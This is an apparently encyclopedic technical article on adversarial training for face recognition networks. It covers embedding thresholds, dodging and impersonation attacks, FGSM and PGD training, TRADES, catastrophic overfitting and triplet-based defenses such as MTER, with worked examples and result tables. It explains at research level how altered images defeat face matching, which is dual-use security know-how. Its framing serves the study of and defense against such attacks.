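# Adversarial training of face recognition models

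## How face recognition decides and how it is attacked

Adversarial training is a way of making a neural network harder to fool. The developer alters training images so that the network gets them wrong, keeps the correct labels, and trains the network on the altered images, usually together with ordinary ones. In face recognition, the aim is a network that still matches a face to its owner after someone has tampered with the picture. A wanted person may want to pass a camera unrecognized, a thief may want to log in to someone else's bank account, and many people want to keep companies from indexing their family photographs. They use adversarial examples, which are images altered on purpose so that the network errs but a person would still recognize the face.

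### From photograph to match

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense strategies* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) describes the stages of a recognition system. A detector first finds the face. An alignment step then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth and moves the face into a standard position. Finally, a neural network turns the aligned crop, often only 112 × 112 pixels, into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for all images of the same person. The early stages also affect accuracy. Alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known recognition network, from 98.87% to 99.63% on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test set of 13,233 photographs.

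Recent systems scale every embedding to length one, so that only its direction counts. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, describe the usual comparison, cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a benchmark that runs the same attacks on 15 ordinary face recognition models and nine defended ones, use the squared distance D instead. For embeddings a and b of length one, the two measures carry the same information:

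D = ‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b = 2 − 2cos(a, b)

D runs from 0 to 4, and the system declares a match when D falls below a threshold. CosFace-IR, a model in the benchmark, has a threshold of 1.552. It is trained with the CosFace loss, which forces a margin between different people's embeddings. Since D = 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between two embeddings, the threshold corresponds to a cosine of 0.224, so embeddings up to about 77 degrees apart still count as the same person.

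The 0.224 threshold does not carry over to other models. When Yang and colleagues trained the same architecture with a different loss, the threshold was 1.083, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.46. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) reports that, before any attack, the similarity between the attacker's face and the intended victim's was 66% in a ResNet50 model and 18% in FaceNet. With a threshold of 0.224, the ResNet50 model would routinely match strangers.

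To choose a threshold, the operator first decides how often the system may accept a stranger, which is called the false accept rate. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, used a rate of 1%. They took 500 unaltered photographs, treated all 124,750 possible pairs as pairs of different people, and set the threshold at the similarity that only 1% of the pairs exceed. Operators with more at stake use much lower rates. According to Kim and colleagues, the US standards institute NIST reports one-to-one results at a false accept rate of one in a million, whereas research on attacks has mostly used settings such as one in a thousand. When Kim and colleagues re-ran an earlier impersonation attack, only about 0.2% of its forged faces passed an estimated one-in-a-million threshold. A strict threshold does not stop impersonation on its own, however. Their own improved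 attack succeeded 33% to 89% of the time at the one-in-a-million rate, depending on the model. A strict threshold also makes it easier for someone to avoid being matched.

### Known and unknown people

Verification asks whether two images show the same person, as when a phone checks that its user is the owner. Identification asks which of many enrolled people an image shows. The distinction between closed-set and open-set systems matters more for training, and *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) builds its evaluation around it. A closed-set system chooses among people it saw in training, so it is an ordinary classifier with one output per person. An open-set system has to compare people it was never trained on. It has no output for them, so the developer can only train it to place images of one person close together and images of different people far apart. The system then verifies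 a person by checking the distance between two images against a threshold, and identifies a person by comparing the new image with everyone on file and picking the nearest match.

Tong and colleagues conclude that open-set systems are more vulnerable than closed-set ones. Their results support this for attacks that make large changes to a small part of the face. An attacker who knew nothing about the VGGFace model could dodge recognition with adversarial stickers in 5% of cases in the closed-set version and 56% in the open-set version. Faint noise over the whole image succeeded less often against the open-set version, in 26% of cases compared with 40%. The two versions aren't fully comparable, because the open-set system used a threshold with a false accept rate of one in a thousand and the closed-set classifier had no threshold.

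### What the attacker wants, and how much may change

Let x be the attacker's photograph, x′ the altered version, and r the reference image on file. Yang and colleagues write the two goals as mirror images:

- **Dodging:** r shows the attacker. Choose x′ to maximize D(x′, r), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.
- **Impersonation:** r shows the victim. Choose x′ to minimize D(x′, r), subject to the same limit.

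To fool CosFace-IR, a dodger must raise D above 1.552, and an impersonator must lower it below that threshold. A closed-set classifier uses no reference image, so the attacker instead lowers the network's confidence in the true identity or raises its confidence in the chosen one.

Yang and colleagues say impersonation is generally harder than dodging, but their white-box measurements on CosFace-IR show the reverse. One standard attack needed a typical change of 1.78 brightness levels per color value to dodge and 1.09 to impersonate. The lenient threshold is probably part of the reason, because it means the dodger starts further from the threshold and the impersonator starts closer to it.

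The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε caps the change to any single color value. Color values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change all 37,632 values in a 112 × 112 color image, each by up to 8 levels.

The ℓ2 measure is the square root of the summed squared changes, so it limits the total but lets the attacker choose how to distribute it. Yang and colleagues divide it by the square root of the number of values, which gives the root-mean-square change per value. With their ℓ2 budget of 4, an attacker could change every value by 4 levels, a quarter of the values by 8, or only about nine values (three pixels) by the full range.

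Neither measure suits every attack. For printed glasses and stickers, Tong and colleagues let pixels change by any amount (255/255), but only inside a mask that covers a small part of the face. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study edits of age, pose and expression. They limit how much the attack can change the internal code from which an image generator draws the face, so their budget has no pixel equivalent. Every budget is supposed to guarantee that the altered image still shows the same person, but this can fail. At the largest budgets in *StyleAT*, human judges also got markedly worse at matching the faces, so Shapira and colleagues present those settings as stress tests.

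### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows both the model and its defense, and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the embedding. A gray-box attacker, as Shapira and colleagues use the term, has the undefended model but does not know about the defense. A black-box attacker has neither, and must either query the system and study its replies or build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers.

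Tong and colleagues tested separately how much an attacker gains from knowing the training data and from knowing the network's architecture, which helps in deciding what to keep secret. They attacked the closed-set VGGFace model with small pixel noise. The attack succeeded 40% of the time with no knowledge of the system, 51% with only the training data, 93% with only the architecture, and 94% with full knowledge. The gap was wider for stickers on FaceNet, where the attack succeeded 1% of the time with only the training data and 92% with only the architecture. Testing a defense only against attackers who guessed the wrong architecture is therefore a weak test.

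### Four measures, and what they leave open

Clean accuracy is measured on unattacked images and robust accuracy on attacked ones. In *StyleAT*, an undefended ResNet recognized 99.1% of same-person pairs from LFW when the images were clean, 93.5% under the smallest editing budget and 39.5% under the largest. These figures cover only same-person pairs. The false accept rate, which is the share of different-person pairs the model wrongly matches, was set at 1% on clean images.

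Attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach their goal. Tong and colleagues compute it as one minus accuracy, which counts images the network would have got wrong anyway as successful attacks. The effect is negligible for a model with 99% clean accuracy, but for a model with 90%, an attack that changes nothing would score 10%.

The fourth measure is the smallest perturbation that succeeds. Yang and colleagues search for it separately on each pair of images, raising and lowering ε until they find the point where the decision flips, and report the median. This method doesn't require picking a budget in advance. A related option is to plot attack success against budget.

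These figures depend on the attack used to measure them, because a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Dodging CosFace-IR took a median change of 2.45 levels when the attacker computed the alteration in a single step, but only 1.78 when the attacker used many small steps. A measured "smallest perturbation" is therefore only the smallest that a particular attack found.

The budget matters even more. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran one noise attack, built on substitute models, at several ℓ∞ budgets. Its dodging success rose from 3.2% at 8/255 to 59.6% at 16/255 and 96.3% at 32/255. A researcher could therefore make a defense or an attack look strong by choosing a favorable budget.

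People often overlook the **threshold**. Parlayıcı and colleagues examined 13 published methods for protecting photographs from face recognition and found that ten were evaluated with the same four threshold values, which date from 2021 or earlier. These values were meant to give a false accept rate of 1%, but most of these evaluations apply them to whole photographs instead of aligned crops, which raises the rate to between 2.3% and 5.4%. This is apparently because the network produces higher similarity scores for photographs of different people when background and framing are included. A threshold that is too low makes impersonation look more successful than it is and dodging look less successful. When Parlayıcı and colleagues corrected the threshold for one impersonation method, AMT-GAN, its success rate fell from 30.2% to 14.1% on the same images.

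The same study also found that measured attack success depends on how the input is prepared. One attack's dodging success was 54.8% when the evaluators shrank the whole photograph to fit the network, and 24.4% when they detected, aligned and cropped the face as a deployed system would. Across the range of attack budgets, the size of this gap varied by a factor of 8.2, while the underlying shift in cosine similarity varied by a factor of only 1.34, because success rates near 0% or 100% have little room to change. Two defenses that look equally ineffective against a very strong attack may therefore differ considerably against a moderate one.

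### What adversarial training is not

Ordinary data augmentation also adds altered images with correct labels to the training set, such as extra poses generated from one photograph. The developer picks changes that are likely to occur in everyday use, without regard to the network's current mistakes. Adversarial training instead uses an attack algorithm to search for the change that most increases the network's error, and the search must be repeated as the network improves.

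Generative adversarial networks (GANs) have little in common with adversarial training beyond the word "adversarial". A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other, one to produce images and the other to distinguish them from real ones, and its purpose is to obtain the image generator. The two are easy to confuse because a GAN can supply the attack images. Shapira and colleagues, for example, use a GAN called StyleGAN3 to produce their edited faces, but the network they harden is the recognizer, a separate network that doesn't generate images.

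Filters such as JPEG compression, blurring or a coarser color scale can remove some of the attacker's noise before the image reaches the recognizer, without changing the network's weights. Adversarial training changes those weights and adds no work during recognition. Filters do hinder some attacks, but the earlier evidence that Shapira and colleagues cite for this involves attackers who did not know a filter was there.

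## What adversarial training does at each training step

In ordinary training, a network processes a small batch of labeled images, a formula called the loss measures how wrong its answers are, and the training program moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Adversarial training does the same but attacks the images before each weight update. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made this practical with an attack that needs only one extra gradient calculation per image. Earlier experiments had used an attack so slow that researchers could hardly explore adversarial training.

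### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the method as a min-max problem. The attacker looks for the change to each image that raises the loss most, and the developer looks for the weights that keep even this raised loss low. Yang and colleagues adapt the problem to face recognition. In slightly simplified notation, their objective is:

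minimize over θ and W: (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; θ, W) ]

- xᵢ is the i-th of n training images, and yᵢ is the person it shows.
- δᵢ is the change to that image, which must stay within the ℓ∞ budget ε.
- θ stands for the weights of the network that produces the embedding. W holds one more set of weights for each person in the training data, which turn the embedding into a probability for each of those people.
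- L is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the true person. It is about 0.01 when p is 99% and about 4.6 when p is 1%.

Other losses can take the place of L, including losses on triplets of faces, which suit systems that compare strangers.

If the loss stays low for every change within the budget, no attack within that budget can succeed on those images. Guaranteeing this would require computing the maximum loss exactly, which nobody can do for a deep network in reasonable time. The training program instead uses the change with the highest loss it can find, and the model's robustness depends heavily on how close that loss is to the maximum.

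One training step then goes like this:

1. Take a batch of images with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and search, for each image, for the change within the budget that raises the loss most.
3. Keep the true label. If the altered photograph of Anna makes the network answer "Maria", the photograph still goes into training as Anna.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images and move θ and W slightly in the direction that lowers it.

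The next batch needs fresh attacks, because the weights have changed.

The weight update treats the altered image as fixed data, even though the worst change to an image depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that the update's direction is correct if the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but in their experiments the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

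### Finding the worst change

The calculation that tells the training program how the loss depends on each weight can also tell it how the loss depends on each pixel. The result is the gradient ∇ₓL. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses it once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The sign function reduces each gradient entry to +1 or −1, so every color value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other change within the budget could raise it more.

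A toy system shows why. Suppose its match score is a weighted sum of three pixel values, with weights (3, −1, 0.5), and an attacker who wants to lower the score may change each pixel by at most 0.1. The attacker lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight:

δ = (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1)

change in score = 3(−0.1) − 1(0.1) + 0.5(−0.1) = −0.45

A genuine match that scored 0.40 above the threshold now scores 0.05 below it. Random noise of the same size would rarely push the score below the threshold. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, only one of the eight possible combinations lowers the score by more than 0.40.

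The gap between the worst change and random noise widens with more pixels, because the damage from the worst change grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, while random changes mostly cancel out. For a 112 × 112 color image with weights of equal size, the worst change moves the score about 194 times as far as typical random noise (the square root of 37,632). Training on noisy images is therefore a poor substitute for adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and their noise-trained networks still misread 86% to 90% of the FGSM images.

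In the toy system, the worst change always reduces a match's margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45, so training against it amounts to requiring that much extra margin from every match. If the second and third pixels carry little information about who is in the picture, training can shrink their weights to almost nothing. The worst change then reduces the margin by only about 0.30, and a match with a margin of 0.40 remains a match.

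The loss of a deep network curves, so the gradient at the original image may point the wrong way further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and recalculating the gradient after each one:

δₜ₊₁ = clip( δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x + δₜ, y)) )

Here t counts the steps and α is the step size. The clip operation reduces any color change larger than ε to ε. Yang and colleagues trained their face models with ε = 8/255, α = 1/255 and nine steps, one more than it takes to move a color value ε away from its original level.

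Mądry and colleagues start the search from a random point within the budget. To see how much the starting point matters, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The attack ended in many different places, but the losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack based on gradients alone will find changes that raise the loss much further. Their experiment can't rule out a few isolated points with much higher loss, though, and it used digits and small object photographs instead of faces.

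### Mixed batches, PGD training and TRADES

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on clean and attacked images together, giving each half of the weight in the loss:

0.5 · L(x, y) + 0.5 · L(x′, y)

On MNIST, adversarial training cut the error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. The trained network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still high, at 81.4%.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) extended the method to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with attacked versions and gave each attacked image 0.3 times the weight of a clean one, so the attacked half supplied about 23% of the total weight. They also drew a random ε between 0 and 16 color levels for every image, because networks trained at a single ε became robust only at that ε.

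In PGD training, Mądry and colleagues replace every image in the batch with an attacked one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, they used seven attack steps of two levels each and a budget of eight levels. The resulting network classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step white-box attack. PGD training also requires a larger network, because the boundary between two classes has to stay outside a whole region around each image. Some of their small networks gave the same answer for every image after PGD training, although they could learn the task from clean images.

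Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES, which gives accuracy and stability separate terms. They start from an exact split of the errors under attack. Some images are wrong even without an attack, and others are right but lie so close to a decision boundary that an allowed change can push them across. Writing f(x) for the network's list of probabilities, TRADES minimizes:

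L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′))

The accuracy term compares the model's prediction on the clean image with the true label. The stability term compares the model's predictions on the clean and attacked images and does not use the label, so a developer could also apply it to unlabeled photographs.

TRADES adds a tiny amount of random noise to the original image before the first PGD step of the inner search. Without the noise, the model's outputs for the original and perturbed images would be identical, so the stability term would be at its minimum, its gradient would be zero, and PGD would never move.

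The factor 1/λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes unstable predictions. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. An extremely high value would defeat the purpose of training, because a network can avoid the penalty entirely by giving every face the same answer.

### When the training attack is too weak

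FGSM takes little compute, which makes training with it alone appealing. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network this way and got a suspicious result. The attack seemed to make images easier to classify, since the network correctly classified 88.7% of FGSM images at ε = 8 but only 76.6% of clean images.

Their explanation is label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to decide how to change the image, and a single step produces such a regular pattern that the network can learn to infer the label from it. In the toy system, every genuine match receives the pattern (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), and an attack to raise the score of a non-match adds the opposite pattern. A flexible network could tell the two apart from the pattern alone, without using the face.

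The leak disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues built the attack without the true label, by pushing each image toward the class the network considered least likely. This fixed the measurement, but the training still gave almost no protection against a many-step version of the attack. At ε = 8, the network trained this way classified 74.5% of images correctly under the one-step attack but only 3.0% under the many-step version, compared with 1.8% for an undefended network.

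A network can also lower its training loss by making the attack fail, which researchers call gradient masking. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that the one-step objective has at least two very different solutions. Either no harmful change exists near the image, or harmful changes exist but the one-step attack misses them. As evidence, the paper reports that one-step attacks on the trained networks produced images that even undefended networks classified easily.

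*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) traces the masking to sharp curvature in the loss around the training images, which makes the slope at an image a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. Early in FGSM training, FGSM and PGD attacks raised the loss by similar amounts, but later PGD raised it far more. In a network trained with PGD, the difference stayed small throughout.

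During FGSM training, accuracy under PGD can drop suddenly, down to 0% even on the training images. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting. According to *SORA* (2026), a paper on a newer one-step method, the drop happens within a few passes through the training data, while accuracy against FGSM rises sharply. A developer who tracks only accuracy against FGSM would think that training was going unusually well. In experiments from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), FGSM training without early stopping ended at 0.00% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for training with ten-step PGD.

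Starting FGSM from a random point helps only to a limited extent. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that on CIFAR-10, random starts delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. At the large budget of 16/255, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports 22.24% accuracy under attack after training with random-start FGSM and 30.65% after training with ten-step PGD.

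Researchers disagree about why random starts help. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* argues that they make the total change smaller on average, and a straight-line estimate of the loss is more reliable over a short distance. An overly large step size brings the collapse back, which fits this account. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead attributes the benefit to the ability to recover from a collapse. In its main experiment, FGSM training ran without random starts but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The network collapsed and recovered several times but ended up robust, while ordinary FGSM training with random starts failed after about 15,000 batches. Both explanations can be partly right, and under either one, a random start alone does not reliably prevent collapse.

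Taking several steps addresses the cause more directly, because PGD measures the slope again after each step and can follow the curve of the loss. The measured robustness still depends on the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with seven steps, and it scored 50.0% against a seven-step attack but 45.8% against a 20-step one. A developer should therefore test with a stronger attack than the one used in training. For one-step training, *Fast is better than free* describes a precaution that takes little compute, in which the developer runs PGD on a small batch at intervals and stops training when accuracy on it collapses.

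### What the search costs

The slowest operation is a gradient pass, in which the program runs the images through the network and then works backward to calculate how the loss responds to changes in the images or weights. Ordinary training needs one pass per batch. Yang and colleagues' nine-step training needs ten, nine to build the attack and one to update the weights, so training that would ordinarily take a day takes about ten days. Zhang and colleagues put the usual slowdown at more than tenfold, and Yang and colleagues list the heavy computation needed for training among the method's drawbacks for face recognition.

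Other variants follow from the same count:

| Training method | Gradient passes per batch, relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|
| FGSM on every image | 2 |
| Nine-step PGD on half the images | 5.5 |
| Seven-step PGD on every image | 8 |
| Nine-step PGD on every image | 10 |
| TRADES with nine steps | about 11 |

TRADES takes slightly more computation because its update backpropagates through both the clean and the attacked image. These figures count the main computations. Measured times also depend on hardware and data loading.

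*Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reduces computation by using each backward pass to update both the model's weights and the image. It replays each batch several times to strengthen the attack, and goes through the dataset proportionally fewer times. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, increasing the replays from two to eight raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 15.4% to 25.9%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 69.2% to 62.1%. Training took about 13 hours in both cases.

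Most later work on reducing computation tries to make one-step training stable. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that before catastrophic overfitting sets in, the attack lowers the loss on a few images instead of raising it. The paper adds a penalty that discourages such images and reports that this eliminates the problem with negligible extra computation. *SORA* (2025) sets the step size separately for each image according to how closely its random starting noise lines up with the gradient. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) discusses N-FGSM, an older remedy that uses stronger noise and drops the clipping step. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) sets out a framework for comparing such methods fairly.

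These methods were developed for image classifiers in general, not specifically for faces. A reliable one-step method would cut ten passes to two. But one-step training can fail without any sign in the training loss, and success on object photographs doesn't guarantee success on faces. Anyone using these methods for face recognition should first test the trained model with many-step attacks on face pairs.

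In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) reuse attacked images from earlier passes through the data. In a small two-dimensional example, their network lost its resistance to the previous pass's attacks while it adapted to the current ones. Their method adds stored attacks to TRADES and gives more weight to those the network handles badly. The stored attacks don't have to be generated again, but the program still computes new ones with PGD and also processes the stored images, so the method gets more use out of each attack without removing any inner steps. They tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but not on faces.

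Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, used face images, but to train detectors that tell real faces from manipulated ones. They attacked only 20% of their training images, using four-step PGD. They apparently prepared these images in advance with detectors that had seen only clean data. This takes much less computation than attacking every batch afresh, but the attacks target those earlier detectors and don't adapt as the new one learns.

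## Training on attacks against face comparison

The training attack described so far targets the true person's label, so it doesn't fit open-set systems, which have no label for most of the people they process. *DiffMI* (2025), a paper on reconstructing faces from stored embeddings, notes that embeddings are common in commercial services such as Amazon Rekognition and Microsoft Azure. Against such systems, an attacker can ignore labels and move one embedding toward or away from another.

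Developers can remove the mismatch by running the comparison attack during training. But training can then fail in a new way, with the network giving every face nearly the same embedding.

### Pushing one face toward another

Zhong and Deng (2019), in *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization*, keep the ordinary classification loss and add a penalty, which they call margin-based triplet embedding regularization (MTER). At the start of each pass through the data, the program randomly makes half of the training people "sources" and the other half "targets". A training step then goes like this:

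1. Pair a source photograph xₛ with a target photograph xₜ of a different person.
2. Search for the change δ, within the ℓ∞ budget, that brings the source's embedding as close as possible to the target's. The search works like PGD, with steps of one color level, and takes about 12 steps for a budget of 10 levels.
3. Compute a penalty, which is zero only if the altered source is still closer to the original source than to the target, by at least a margin m.
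4. Add the penalty to the classification loss and update the weights.

Writing E(x) for the embedding, scaled to length one, the penalty for one pair is:

R = max(0, m + ‖E(xₛ + δ) − E(xₛ)‖² − ‖E(xₛ + δ) − E(xₜ)‖²)

The search in step 2 uses labels only to make sure that the two photographs show different people, so an attacker can run the same search on strangers.

Suppose the two embeddings are 80 degrees apart, m is 0.2, and the attack turns the source's embedding 50 degrees toward the target. The squared distances follow from 2 − 2cos θ:

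to the original source: 2 − 2cos 50° = 0.714

to the target: 2 − 2cos 30° = 0.268

R = 0.2 + 0.714 − 0.268 = 0.646

Training adjusts the weights to shrink this number. Once the attack can turn the embedding by only 20 degrees, the distances are 0.121 and 1.000, and the penalty is zero. Without a margin, the penalty would reach zero once the turn fell to 40 degrees, where the altered face's embedding is halfway to the other person's. With a margin of 0.2 it reaches zero at about 35 degrees, and with a margin of 1.2 at about 12 degrees.

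Zhong and Deng used margins of 0.2, 1.2 and 1.4 for their three face datasets. In tests on handwritten digits, a larger margin made a small network more robust and slightly less accurate on clean images, but made no difference to a larger network.

### Results on digits and faces

Zhong and Deng compared MTER with one-step adversarial training on the MNIST digits, using a large limit of 76 color levels on the change to each pixel. The one-step network scored 99.9% against the one-step attack but 3.1% against an iterative attack on the label. The MTER network scored 96.8% against the one-step attack and 98.7% against the iterative one. MTER networks scored between 90.1% and 97.7% against attacks built on substitute models, while one-step networks scored between 45.2% and 95.6%.

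The white-box comparison favors MTER, because MTER trains on a many-step attack while its rival trains on a one-step attack, and one-step training often gives false robustness. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) report in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* that many-step adversarial training with ordinary label attacks scored 95.95% against an iterative attack on MNIST. The set-ups differ, but most of the 95-point gap probably comes from the number of steps. The digit test is still informative, because the network withstood attacks on labels even though MTER's added attack targeted embeddings. This makes sense, since the network computes the label from the embedding, so a small change in the embedding will seldom change the label.

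For faces, Zhong and Deng started from ResNet-50 networks trained with ArcFace, a margin loss similar to CosFace. They fine-tuned these networks with MTER, usually for at most three passes through the data. They used all 13,233 LFW photographs as attackers against each of five target people, for a total of 66,165 attacks per setting. An attack succeeded if the altered photograph was closer to the target than a threshold with a false accept rate of one in a thousand. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the networks on images from the same embedding attack but without the MTER penalty.

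The table gives hit rates and accuracies in percent. YTF (YouTube Faces) is a test set of face videos. The first three attacks move embeddings, and the fourth targets a label.

| Training data | Fine-tuning | One-step, ε = 10 | Many-step, ε = 5 | Many-step, ε = 10 | Label attack, ε = 10 | LFW | YTF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | none | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 99.5 | 95.6 |
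| CASIA-WebFace | attacked images only | 5.1 | 5.7 | 49.5 | 0.8 | 99.4 | 94.7 |
| CASIA-WebFace | MTER | 2.0 | 3.5 | 27.4 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 94.8 |
| VGGFace2 | none | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 97.7 |
| VGGFace2 | attacked images only | 3.1 | 5.5 | 63.8 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 97.2 |
| VGGFace2 | MTER | 4.6 | 6.1 | 35.6 | 0.1 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| MS1M | none | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 69.2 | 99.7 | 97.0 |
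| MS1M | attacked images only | 45.4 | 20.1 | 62.6 | 0.1 | 99.6 | 96.2 |
| MS1M | MTER | 4.1 | 7.9 | 61.4 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 96.9 |
| MS1M, then VGGFace2 | MTER | 9.6 | 6.2 | 19.5 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 96.8 |

Without a defense, almost any stranger could pass for any of the five targets. MTER cut the hit rate to between 3.5% and 7.9% at a budget of five levels. At a budget of ten levels, the hit rate with MTER was still 27% to 61% when the developers used a single dataset. Accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changed, and accuracy on videos fell by 0.1 to 0.8 points.

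The comparison models help separate the effect of the penalty from that of training on attacked images. At ten levels, the penalty nearly halved the many-step hit rate on two datasets but made almost no difference on MS1M. On VGGFace2, the model without the penalty did slightly better against the two weaker attacks. MS1M contains 85,164 people, while the other datasets contain about 10,000 each. For models trained on that many people, Zhong and Deng recommend fine-tuning on a dataset with fewer. Doing so with VGGFace2 lowered the hit rate from 61.4% to 19.5%. They also used different margins for different datasets, so the number of people may not fully explain the results.

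All of these face attacks are impersonations, so the results provide little evidence about dodging. MTER trains against movement toward a particular other person, whereas a dodger can move away from the reference in any direction. The many-step attack used in testing is also the one used in training, so a stronger search might succeed more often.

### A robust classifier with movable embeddings

A label test can be misleading, as the last attack in the table shows. When the target is someone outside the training set, Zhong and Deng first have the network label the target as the training person they most resemble. The attacker then tries to get the same label. This attack succeeded only 0.0% to 0.8% of the time against the defended models. Yet the many-step embedding attack, with the same budget of ten levels, succeeded 61.4% of the time against the MS1M model with MTER.

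A two-dimensional example shows how both results can hold for one model. Suppose the network classifies photographs of two people, Anna at 0 degrees and Maria at 90 degrees, by assigning each embedding to the nearer direction. The embeddings of their photographs lie within 10 degrees of these directions, and an attack can turn any embedding by up to 30 degrees. An attacked photograph of Anna is then at most 40 degrees from her direction, short of the boundary at 45, so the classifier's robust accuracy is 100%.

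Now the operator uses the same embeddings to compare strangers and accepts two images as the same person if they are less than 25 degrees apart. The system correctly treats two strangers at 30 and 65 degrees as different people. If the first alters his photograph so that its embedding turns 30 degrees toward the second, the two are only 5 degrees apart and the system accepts him. Dodging works even for Anna, because if her reference is at −5 degrees and her new photograph is at 5, the attack can move the new one to 35. The classifier still labels it "Anna", but the images are now 40 degrees apart and the system rejects the match.

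Verification requires embeddings to stay close to where they were before the attack, rather than just on the right side of a boundary between known people, which is enough for a classifier.

Some of the measured gap may arise because the label attack is harder. For it to succeed, one training person must outscore thousands of others, and that person may be some distance from the target. Even against the undefended MS1M model, the label attack succeeded only 69.2% of the time, compared with 100% for the embedding attack. The defended models had also trained on embedding attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how well training on label attacks alone protects strangers. It does show that a near-perfect score against label attacks is not evidence that face comparisons are safe.

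The same problem arises when a system uses embeddings to cluster faces, as a photo app may do when it sorts unlabeled faces into groups without comparing each pair to a threshold. Ke (2025), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning*, found that existing defenses for embedding models could not be reused for clustering, and that defenses adapted from classifiers did not work satisfactorily either. Ke proposes combining adversarial training with an ensemble and reports much better results on three datasets.

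### Which photograph to alter, and whom to compare it with

MTER is a version of the triplet loss, which many embedding models use without any attack. A triplet has an anchor a, a positive p that shows the same person, and a negative n that shows someone else. With d for distance and γ for the margin, the loss is:

max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + γ)

In MTER, the altered source is the anchor, the original source is the positive and the target is the negative. Mao and colleagues added a triplet term to the adversarial training of object classifiers, though their training attack still targeted the label. They also altered the anchor, because it appears in both distances and so provides more training signal.

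Their CIFAR-10 results suggest the choice of negative matters more than the choice of anchor. Under a 20-step PGD attack with 20 random restarts, their method scored 50.03%. Altering the positive instead of the anchor lowered the score to 49.15%. Drawing the negative at random, instead of taking the nearest one in the batch, lowered it to 45.55%, barely above the 45.21% of ordinary PGD training. A random negative is usually so far away that the triplet already satisfies the margin, so the network learns nothing from it.

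"Nearest" has to mean nearest after the attack. Suppose the closest other person to Anna's clean photograph is Nora, at a distance of 0.9, with Maria at 1.0. The attack pushes the photograph toward Maria. It is now 0.6 from Anna's other photograph, 0.5 from Maria and 1.1 from Nora. With a margin of 0.2:

Nora as negative: max(0, 0.6 − 1.1 + 0.2) = 0

Maria as negative: max(0, 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.2) = 0.3

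A program that had picked Nora as the negative before the attack would miss the mistake. In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2019) therefore take the negative from the class into which the attack pushed the image. Shapira and colleagues follow them in choosing negatives for their edited faces. MTER avoids this problem by picking the target first and then attacking toward it.

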